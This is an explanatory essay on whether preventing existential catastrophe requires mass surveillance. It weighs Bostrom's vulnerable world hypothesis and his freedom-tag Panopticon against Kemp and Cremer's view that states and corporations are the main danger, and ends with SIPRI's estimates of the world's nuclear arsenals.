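# Does preventing existential catastrophe require mass surveillance?

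## What would it mean for survival to require mass surveillance?

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population, including people who are not suspected of anything. Governments usually defend it as a tool against crime and terrorism. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that technology may one day enable almost anybody to destroy civilisation, and that only continuous monitoring of everybody could then prevent it. Critics reply that only a few states and companies can cause destruction on that scale, and that treaties, inspections and regulation can restrain them without monitoring everybody.

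The two sides often talk past each other, because words such as "catastrophe" and "necessary" can mean several things in this debate.

### Existential risk and global catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. The Black Death of the fourteenth century is the usual example of a global catastrophe that was not existential, since the societies it struck eventually regained their numbers. It never reached the Americas, but Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp note in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that most definitions of a global catastrophe include it.

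An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. A repressive world government that nobody could ever remove would count as one, since it would close off nearly every better future. Surveillance of everyone might therefore prevent one existential catastrophe but help cause another.

Cremer and Kemp object that the second half of the definition depends on a contestable view of humanity's prospects. In earlier work, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. They point out that, on that view, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be classed with extinction in a nuclear war. They also doubt that anyone can tell in advance which disasters humanity would recover from. Both objections cast more doubt on borderline cases of existential catastrophe than on central ones. Cremer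 and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and few would choose an unending tyranny.

Bostrom's 2019 argument depends on the risk of civilisational "devastation" rather than on existential risk. By devastation he means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He chose this lower threshold because he thought even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept a great deal more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. That may be right, but showing that only surveillance could prevent devastation does not show that only surveillance could prevent an existential catastrophe. Bostrom treats the existential version as a separate hypothesis.

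The word "catastrophic" has a far lower threshold in some recent discussions of AI. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he and his co-authors count an act of terrorism as a major AI-enabled event if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They took those figures from AI laws. Bostrom's threshold requires more than twenty million times as many deaths. An attack that met the legal definition would be terrible, but weak evidence that small groups can threaten civilisation.

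### Threat models

A threat model describes how someone could cause a harm. It specifies an actor, a motive, a capability (the knowledge, skill and materials) and an opportunity to use that capability before somebody intervenes. Two classes of actor recur throughout the debate. Powerful actors are states, armed forces and large companies. Small actors are individuals and small groups who act without the resources of a state or large company.

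A hypothetical weapon shows why the actor matters so much. The weapon is a refrigerator-sized machine that makes all grain within a thousand kilometres sterile. A few dozen of them running together would starve most of humanity.

Whether surveillance would help depends partly on who builds these machines and why. If a government builds them because it expects a rival to do the same, the remedies are the usual ones of arms control: a treaty, inspectors with a right of entry, and perhaps a credible threat of retaliation. Cameras on the country's citizens would contribute very little, since the same government would own them. If a company sells the machines as weedkillers after badly misjudging their range, there is no plot to uncover, and the useful measures are licensing and independent tests. But if a man with a rented warehouse wants the harvests to fail and does not mind starving along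 with everyone else, neither treaties nor the threat of punishment will stop him. Somebody has to keep the parts from him or notice him assembling them. If every hardware shop sells the parts, somebody has to notice him.

The machine is the same in each case, but surveilling the population looks useful only in the last. Political scientists make a related point about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening punishment. The essay *We're all going to die?* observes that deterrence works on states but much less well on terrorist groups.

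People can also do enormous harm without wanting to. Émile P. Torres (2016) imagined a world of 10 billion people in which 500 of them have access to a "doomsday button". If each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade, and the accidents are independent, the probability that at least one person presses it in a decade is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99 per cent. With nine holders, the number of states that now possess nuclear weapons, the probability is under 9 per cent. The spread of a dangerous technology is therefore alarming even if nobody is malicious. Surveillance that looks for hostile intent would find none in these 500 people, but a safety catch on the button might prevent the catastrophe.

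### Mass surveillance and targeted monitoring

Targeted monitoring means watching particular suspects, materials, facilities, transactions or organisations because of their link to a danger. Three things help distinguish it from mass surveillance: whom the system watches, what suspicion it requires before it starts, and what it records. The five cases below include a body-worn camera for everyone, which Bostrom ironically calls a "freedom tag".

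| Case | People covered | Suspicion needed | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk telephone database | Every subscriber | None | Numbers, times and lengths of calls, without the words spoken | Mass |
| Warrant | A named suspect or address | Evidence that satisfies a judge | Whatever the warrant permits, sometimes including conversations | Targeted |
| Laboratory background check | Applicants for sensitive posts | None about the person; the post itself gives access to something dangerous | Identity, criminal record, work history | Targeted |
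| Weapons inspection | Particular sites and their staff | None, if a treaty provides for routine visits | Materials, equipment and logbooks | Targeted |
| Body-worn camera for everyone | Everyone | None | Continuous sound and pictures | Mass |

The background check shows that the test involves more than whether a person is under suspicion. A laboratory may check an applicant it has no reason to distrust, because the job would bring her close to a dangerous pathogen. She can also avoid the check by taking other work, but nobody can avoid a system that covers the whole population.

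Targeted surveillance can also be very intrusive. Bostrom envisages nuclear inspections as intrusive as necessary to guarantee that no state rebuilds a bomb. A warrant to bug one flat yields far more about its occupant than a telephone database holds about any single subscriber. What a system can detect depends on how much it collects about each person, as well as how many people it covers. A telephone database might reveal that a man with a warehouse rang a supplier, but it could not show him assembling a machine there. To catch people at that stage, as Bostrom has in mind, a state would need something much closer to camera surveillance. The record of existing telephone programmes is therefore relevant but not conclusive evidence about his proposal.

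Two of the designs Bostrom discusses somewhat blur the line between mass and targeted surveillance. The freedom-tag scheme is mass surveillance because it records everybody before there is any suspicion, though a defender could say that hardly anyone is really under observation, since software interprets the recordings and passes only suspicious scenes to a human officer. Bostrom also quotes a description of compulsory cameras in homes that can be activated only with a warrant. Their use would be targeted, but because everyone would have them, a change of law or government could turn them into a system of mass surveillance.

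Bostrom also recommends measures other than mass surveillance, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and having a small number of closely monitored providers manufacture DNA. He claims that these measures protect against a limited set of dangers and may not protect for long.

### Three meanings of "requires"

Someone who says that survival requires mass surveillance may mean that surveillance is necessary, because no combination of other measures would reduce the danger to a tolerable level. They may mean that it is sufficient, so humanity would be safe once the system was running. Or they may mean that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. These claims are easy to confuse, and Bostrom takes a different position on each.

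Bostrom writes that surveillance of everyone "may thus be necessary to stabilize a Type-1 vulnerability", meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that small actors would probably devastate civilisation with it. This claim matters only if such a technology awaits discovery, which he regards as an open question. He also says of surveillance that "on its own it is not sufficient", because a state that perfectly controls its own citizens can still start a war. He thinks surveillance and strong global governance together would deal with most of the dangers he considers, but he offers no overall judgment on whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its drawbacks.

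Bostrom's readers disagree about how much those qualifications matter. A commenter on the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread him, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a certain kind of technology exists. Cremer and Kemp describe surveillance and preventive policing as his "preferred solution" and point to the policy recommendations at the head of his article. The commenter's reading is more accurate on the logic, but Cremer and Kemp are right that the article is more than a thought experiment. Bostrom says that even the possibility of such a technology is a reason to favour stronger surveillance, roughly in proportion to its probability, and that a system might have to be in place before the technology arrives.

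The three claims are separate, so refuting one doesn't refute the others. If locked laboratories and controls on materials could keep the danger tolerably low, mass surveillance would be unnecessary. It might still be worth having as a second safeguard if it were cheap and hard to abuse. Bostrom thinks a cheap enough system could pay for itself through ordinary crime prevention. If mass surveillance could never prevent a nuclear war, it would not be sufficient, but it might still be the only defence against the man with the warehouse.

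Surveillance could be necessary to prevent existential catastrophe even if its harms outweigh its benefits. People ought then to refuse the only effective protection, and humanity would have to live with the danger or keep the dangerous technology from being built. Showing that surveillance is too harmful therefore does not show that it is unnecessary. Catherine Brewer (2022) concludes in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea as things stand, and Bostrom could accept that without giving up his conditional claim.

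Cremer and Kemp write that there is little evidence that such policies are "either necessary or effective". They dispute necessity by arguing that states can halt or delay dangerous technologies, and effectiveness by citing the lack of evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Even if the point about effectiveness holds for every future system, it does not show that mass surveillance is unnecessary, because a measure that works poorly can still be the only one available.

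### Marginal benefit

Most practical decisions depend on the third claim. It should be judged by the marginal benefit of mass surveillance, which is the risk reduction it adds to what less intrusive measures already achieve. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe over a century is 10 per cent if nobody does anything, that targeted measures cut it to 2 per cent, and that adding mass surveillance would cut it to 1.5 per cent. The marginal benefit of mass surveillance is then half a percentage point. An advocate who compared mass surveillance with doing nothing would claim a benefit of 8.5 points, but targeted measures alone would achieve 8 of those.

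Half a percentage point may still matter a great deal when billions of lives are at stake, but to justify the system it would have to outweigh all the system's drawbacks, including any added risk of permanent tyranny. Necessity is also partly a matter of values. In this example it depends on whether a 2 per cent risk is tolerable, which no measurement can settle. Cremer and Kemp would leave such choices to democratic deliberation, since people disagree about whether Bostrom's remedy is appealing or appalling.

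### Bostrom and Kemp

Bostrom published the hypothesis in 2019, while he was at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Kemp, a historian at the University of Cambridge, became one of its most persistent critics. He and Cremer circulated the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021. Kemp is now writing a book on the history and future of mass surveillance, according to an interview in the German newspaper taz, *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen* (2026).

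Kemp's answer to Bostrom is that the danger comes from the top of society. The website of CSER, the Cambridge centre where he works, quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power." In a 2025 Guardian interview, reprinted by the Burlington Gazette as *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blamed "small groups" for these threats. He meant the arms industry, big technology firms and fossil fuel companies, which are powerful, unlike the small groups that worry Bostrom. He and Cremer add that the organisations that create the hazards often also control the surveillance apparatus.

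Bostrom accepts that states can be the danger. He puts them in a separate category and doubts that watching citizens more closely would help against them. The disagreement is about how likely the man with the warehouse is ever to own a working machine, and whether guarding against him justifies giving more power to governments and companies that could already do the damage.

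## What is the argument for watching everyone?

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible technology, and humanity can't put a ball back once it has drawn it. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, because inventors are after money, fame and citations and can seldom tell a ball's colour before drawing it.

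The metaphor cannot show that the urn contains a black ball. He takes the possibility seriously mainly because nuclear weapons might have been one, as far as anyone knew when physicists first thought of them.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard then thought of the chain reaction, which both reactors and atomic bombs depend on. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

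Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had then closed every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Physicists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have banned glass and confiscated batteries, but broken glass would still have been lying around and some people would have hidden their batteries.

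In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and governments keep order with informants, police raids, continuous digital monitoring and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb anymore. If the survivors rebuilt, they would eventually regain glass, electricity and the knowledge of how to make the bomb. This matters for existential risk because, although enough people might survive the destruction of hundreds of cities to recover, the loss would be permanent if every recovery ended the same way.

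Real nuclear weapons are hard to make because of the material they need, not the energy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen estimates that as much energy as a one-kiloton explosion releases would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated in oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a blaze that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Humanity could be in a similar position without suspecting it, though the thought experiment is not evidence that it is.

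### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present world order, which he describes by three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crime virtually impossible, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so caused them great harm.

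Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. Either would be far worse than anything in living memory. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. But humanity could probably recover from some events of this size.

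Setting the threshold below existential catastrophe makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also reduces the harm that surveillance would prevent. Someone who would accept a small added risk of permanent tyranny to avoid extinction might well refuse the same risk to avoid a disaster from which survivors could rebuild.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom thinks technology could devastate civilisation in four ways, and easy nukes are an example of only one. He says surveillance is central to preventing that one, but of limited or doubtful use against the other three.

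| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What surveillance would contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual probably brings it about | Easy nukes | It could intercept attackers during their preparations |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have both the ability and an incentive to cause devastation | "Safe first strike", a nuclear war that the side striking first expects to survive | Unclear; it might help verify treaties or might make conflict worse |
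| Type-2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | "Worse global warming", with a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Usually little, since states can penalise polluters afterwards |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | He describes no protective role for it |

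Bostrom worries that better domestic control could do harm in Type-2a cases. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Some Type-2b cases are exceptions. For example, an invention could let criminal organisations grow far larger than they can today, and states might be able to suppress them only with new powers of surveillance.

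A Type-0 catastrophe can happen without anyone intending harm. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. In 1942 scientists on the American atomic bomb project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that it would not. If the atmosphere had been flammable and they had made a similar mistake, life on Earth would have ended in 1945. Mass surveillance could not have corrected such an error.

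The case for watching everyone therefore rests almost entirely on Type-1.

### How easy, and how destructive?

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much damage each attack does and how many people can carry one out. Bostrom gives two examples. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability, since the great majority of cities could well escape. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same year's work by the same team produces a biological agent, and a single release kills billions. He expects civilisation would probably last only a few years in that case. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

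Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. One in a million is about 8,200 people today. If each of them carried out one attack, the attacks would have to kill an average of 150,000 people to reach the threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. That average is close to the higher estimates of the death toll at Hiroshima. If only one in a hundred attacks succeeded, each successful attack would have to kill 15 million people. A single successful attack would have to kill 1.2 billion.

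He gives no data for the one-in-a-million figure. He infers it from the diversity of human character, arguing that for any act, however self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. The figure also counts individuals, but both of his "moderately easy" cases need teams. Five people with this very rare wish would have to find and trust one another, and work together for a year without anyone informing on them.

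### Why the other defences fail

Bostrom considers several less drastic defences before he turns to surveillance. Giving up all technological progress would mean permanent stagnation, which he regards as an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research makes more sense. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because it could make bomb material easier to produce. But he expects such restraint mainly to buy time. Controls on materials work much better for scarce materials like plutonium than for common ones like glass.

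Secrecy has the weakness illustrated by Szilard's dilemma, and even perfect secrecy would not prevent independent discovery. The real Szilard did persuade some colleagues not to publish on nuclear fission before the war. More recently, a dispute over whether to publish certain bird flu results may have drawn more attention to them than quiet publication would have. Deterrence is useful against most criminals, but members of the apocalyptic residual would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

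The remaining option is to change people's motives, perhaps through education or better psychiatric care. Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly reduce the danger by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation with some future technology. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely.

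Suppose that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation lies between 1 and 10,000, with each of the four orders of magnitude equally likely, and that 10,000 people are willing to attack, so that devastation is certain. Halving the number of willing attackers to 5,000 prevents this only if more than 5,000 are needed. The interval from 5,000 to 10,000 covers log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude, so the risk falls by 0.3 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent. With a range of three orders of magnitude it would fall by 10 per cent, and with six by 5 per cent.

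A good but imperfect surveillance system would likewise reduce the risk by much less than its success rate suggests. In this example, catching half of the attackers would also reduce the risk by only 7.5 per cent. Catching 90 per cent would leave 1,000 attackers and reduce the risk by a quarter, and catching 99 per cent would reduce it by half. This is consistent with Bostrom's call for policing of "extremely high reliability".

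### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could observe every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted audio and video, and software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

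The system has some privacy protections. It blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until investigators need to see them, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, the software sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it worth investigating. In another, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. That would be targeted monitoring, though very intrusive, and it would work only if the list contained the right names.

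Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, the system could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. World output that year was a little under $90 trillion at market exchange rates, so the system would have taken about 1.2 per cent of it. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was more than $130 trillion and the share about 0.8 per cent. His claim was therefore true only at purchasing power parity. Covering today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion, and world output at market rates has only recently grown large enough for that to be about 1 per cent.

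Market exchange rates are probably the better guide to the price of cameras and computing, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing power is more relevant to officers' wages. This difference hardly affects the argument, and it matters more that the $140 is hypothetical. That is 38 cents a day to record, transmit, store and analyse a person's every waking hour and to pay the people who respond. Bostrom says prices are falling towards this sort of level, but he does not calculate what the system would cost.

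The system would also have to be worldwide. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would leave every other country exposed. Bostrom says other states would have good grounds to complain, even if the country declined because its constitution protects privacy. This is why he pairs surveillance with strong global governance.

### The argument in premises

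The argument can be set out in six premises:

1. If technological development continues, somebody will eventually discover a technology with which small actors could devastate civilisation, in one attack or in many separate ones.
2. The knowledge and materials needed to use it will reach a great many people.
3. Enough of those people will want to use it, whatever it costs them.
4. Nothing short of mass surveillance will keep the probability of devastation tolerably low.
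5. Monitoring everyone would let states intercept almost every attempt in time.
6. Every state will run such a system, or other states will make it do so.

If the first four premises are true, mass surveillance is necessary to keep the danger tolerably low. The last two are needed to show that it would work. Bostrom does not assert the first premise. He takes the argument to give a reason to favour both surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This overstates the case for surveillance alone, because the hypothesis could be true solely because of arms races or pollution, which would give hardly any support to watching individuals. The case for surveillance depends on the probability of a Type-1 vulnerability that surveillance can contain and other measures cannot. Someone who gave each of the first four premises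 an even chance of being true if the earlier ones are would put the probability of all four at about 6 per cent. That is far from negligible with over a billion lives at stake, but the fifth and sixth premises would reduce it further.

Chris Leong (2020) made a shorter version of the argument in an online forum post, *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, and a reader noted its resemblance to Bostrom's paper. Leong argues that superweapons now accessible mainly to states will eventually reach small groups, and that once many groups have them, somebody is almost certain to use one. In Leong's view, education could not completely prevent this without becoming brainwashing, and genetically engineering people to be less violent is also a terrifying prospect. Leong therefore favours a surveillance system that would look only for threats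 above a certain scale and ignore everything else, but expects many people to oppose it by reflex. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might one day persuade them, but Leong is unsure of this and so thinks it is worth trying to build support.

In the third step, Leong considers what could *completely* prevent such attacks. Neither an education programme nor a surveillance system would do that. The narrow purpose also limits intrusion less than it might seem, because software would have to examine everyone's conduct to find the few large threats.

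One respondent proposed targeted records instead, modeled on American gun control. Federal law requires gun dealers to keep records of their sales for at least 20 years, and companies that sell synthetic biology products could do the same. Leong replied that limited systems work decently for guns but would probably fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions. Greater destructiveness makes each failure deadlier, but it does not by itself make purchases harder to trace. How traceable they are depends on whether the weapon needs anything unusual.

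### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Bostrom's discussion of the Panopticon offers evidence for both sides of the dispute over his intentions. He discusses its cost and its benefits for ordinary policing, as an advocate would. But he also says he chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as a reminder of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that "this paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identifies two weaknesses in the world order and describes what a general remedy would require. But the same article reports that he suggested a system of mass government surveillance in a conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED.

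Bostrom says the hypothesis favours only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns, so it provides no reason to police dissent or petty crime. But his support is still alarmingly broad. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency.

His practical advice starts with partial measures, mostly in biotechnology. But he also urges anyone with influence over policing in general to consider that fundamental change may be the only general protection. He says the hypothesis should count in favour of surveillance, but he does not go as far as recommending it.

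### Is the claim true by definition?

Some critics reject even the conditional claim, arguing that cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could deal with an engineered pandemic without surveillance. Defenders answer that assuming a Type-1 vulnerability already means assuming that such measures fail, since otherwise devastation would not be extremely likely.

The defenders are right about the definition, but their answer makes the conditional claim nearly trivial. Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability by what would happen in the semi-anarchic default condition, and he defines that condition partly by a lack of surveillance good enough to stop almost any crime. If a technology makes devastation extremely likely under that condition, people can avoid it only by changing the condition, removing or countering the technology, or being very lucky.

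The definition gives no reason to choose surveillance over the other options. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, and he needs separate arguments to show that protection, secrecy and the rest would not be enough. He can stipulate this for an imaginary technology, but someone has to demonstrate it for a real one. Nuclear weapons are very destructive, but they do not currently create a Type-1 vulnerability because small groups cannot get the material. An easy way to make plutonium might change that. Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how well ordinary defences work against it, so calling it Type-1 cannot prove that those defences fail.

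Bostrom also makes an argument that does not depend on the definition. Targeted measures protect only against foreseen dangers, whereas a state that watched everyone might be able to respond to unforeseen ones. This advantage is real but limited, because the software in a freedom tag can flag only behaviour that there is some reason to suspect. A man placing a piece of metal between two panes of glass would look harmless until the authorities knew the recipe. Bostrom acknowledges that success would depend on how long the preparations took, how visible they were and whether they differed from innocent behaviour.

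### Nielsen's assessment

Nielsen accepts more of the argument than most critics do. He calls simple, cheap and almost ungovernable methods of mass destruction "recipes for ruin", and the possibility that they exist has made him doubt whether open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even under the present world order, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts take this for granted.

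He also doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual sense. It concerns every technology humanity might ever reach, so a long run of harmless inventions could not refute it. How dangerous an invention is also depends on its surroundings, just as the danger of fire depends on building materials and fire brigades. People therefore tend to rely on intuitions from their own fields. A physicist who has studied chain reactions may expect dangerous discoveries that an economist would not.

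Yet Nielsen calls universal surveillance an extreme solution, best considered if the hypothesis is highly likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He finds it "not at all clear any benefit is worth the cost", and he suspects there are other solutions, though he does not name any. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that even a modest probability counts in favour of surveillance, and that by the time the danger is imminent it may be too late to build the system.

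Nielsen is still reluctant to dismiss the idea. He is surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency appear to have harmed individuals so little, given how much they know about them. He asks whether engineers and lawyers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. Bostrom has a similar hope for systems that operate only when several independent parties give permission. Neither offers a working design. Nielsen finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, since that leaves obvious improvements to try.

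## Are states and companies the main danger, as they are with nuclear weapons?

Luke Kemp wants the public to oversee the organisations that build dangerous technologies, instead of having governments watch the public. He made this case in a BBC Future article, *Agents of Doom* (2021), and developed it in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that a few secretive and powerful organisations produce the gravest risks. "It is not about human nature," he says in the Burlington Gazette interview.

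### Capability, incentive and accountability

The thesis combines claims about who can cause a catastrophe, who has a reason to risk one, and who gets away with it. These claims need separate tests, because an organisation could have the power to end civilisation but no reason to use it.

The simplest claim is that large organisations have capabilities that individuals lack. As the online essay *Who shapes global risk* (2026) summarises *Agents of Doom*, nobody can build a nuclear weapon in a backyard, and no individual's way of life noticeably changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to the essay, 28 companies make and maintain American nuclear weapons, and about 100 producers account for most carbon dioxide emissions.

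Kemp thinks these organisations accept the risk of a catastrophe, without wanting one, because they profit from taking it or fear falling behind a rival, while most of the harm would fall on other people. He calls such situations "Goliath traps", in which each participant pursues its own interest and all end up worse off, as in an arms race. He denies that people fall into these traps naturally. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he said that volunteers who play out such situations as laboratory games tend to avoid the bad outcome once they can talk to each other. In his view, states and corporations do worse because they promote ruthless, status-seeking people and come to behave like them.

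The laboratory evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the volunteers play for small sums and do not fear annihilation. Talking helps less when neither side can check what the other says. American and Soviet leaders talked for decades, with a direct line between their capitals from 1963, but went on building warheads until the 1980s.

Kemp complains that secrecy and lobbying protect these organisations from being held accountable by the people they endanger. Fossil fuel companies knew about global warming for decades and paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. He suggests giving juries of randomly chosen citizens authority over such companies, and thinks a jury at Exxon in the 1980s would almost certainly have refused to bury the company's climate research. Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast, objected that oil companies are "the pushers, we're the users". Kemp answered that the companies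 had done all they could to prevent an honest discussion of the alternatives.

Both men have a point about blame, but the policy question doesn't depend on who is at fault. A hundred producers are much easier to regulate than eight billion customers, and regulating them doesn't require cameras in people's homes.

### Is dangerous technology inevitable?

Cremer and Kemp list "an apparent commitment to technological determinism" among the faults of the dominant approach to existential risk, which they trace to Bostrom. Technological determinism is the view that technology advances regardless of what people decide. Kemp said on the podcast that many of his colleagues hold some version of it. If those colleagues are right, humanity can only prepare for whatever technologies come next, and surveillance may look like a sensible preparation. But if governments and companies choose which technologies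 to develop, they could choose not to develop some of them.

The charge of determinism fits Bostrom's urn better than it fits his argument. The image of a hand reaching into an urn leaves out who employs and funds researchers, but Bostrom suggests replacing the hand with a crowd of prospectors who compete for gold, glory and citations. He also wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He says this makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because the order matters. A vaccine, for example, is more useful before a plague than after it. But he dismisses a general halt to research as unrealistic, and he addresses his advice to individual researchers, funders and legislators while saying little about the rivalries and contracts that shape their decisions. Cremer and Kemp are right that this is an important omission, though Bostrom is not a strict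 determinist.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to each side. Many scientists on the American project justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and then carried on after Germany's defeat. Szilard tried and failed to persuade the government to demonstrate the weapon over an unpopulated area. After the war many of his colleagues favoured international control, but they no longer had much influence over policy. People could have decided differently at each of these points.

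Kemp imagines handing one of those decisions to a "Trinity jury" of 100 randomly chosen Americans. In July 1945, with Germany already beaten, they would have had to decide whether to carry out the first nuclear test, knowing that physicists could not entirely rule out that it would ignite the atmosphere. Kemp thinks they would almost certainly have refused, according to *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of him. That is doubtful, because the physicists' calculations indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the jurors would have known that their country was still at war with Japan. In a Gallup poll the following month, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. Jurors might have been more careful when their own lives were at risk, but Kemp has no evidence that they would have stopped the test.

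The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom thinks it would have succeeded within another year or two even without its spies in the American project. An American refusal might therefore have delayed nuclear weapons without preventing them. Kemp rejects the excuse that somebody else will build a dangerous thing if you don't, and compares it to that of a concentration camp guard. Anyone who relies on restraint to keep the world safe still has to consider that the prediction can be accurate, even though it is a poor moral defence.

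### Who has the weapons

Kemp's claim about capability is strongest for nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. As far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons.

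| Warheads in January 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles for potential use | About 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| On high alert on ballistic missiles | 2,100 to 2,200 |

The United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads and nearly all of those on high alert. China has about 620, 20 more than a year earlier. Even if China passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia has now, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

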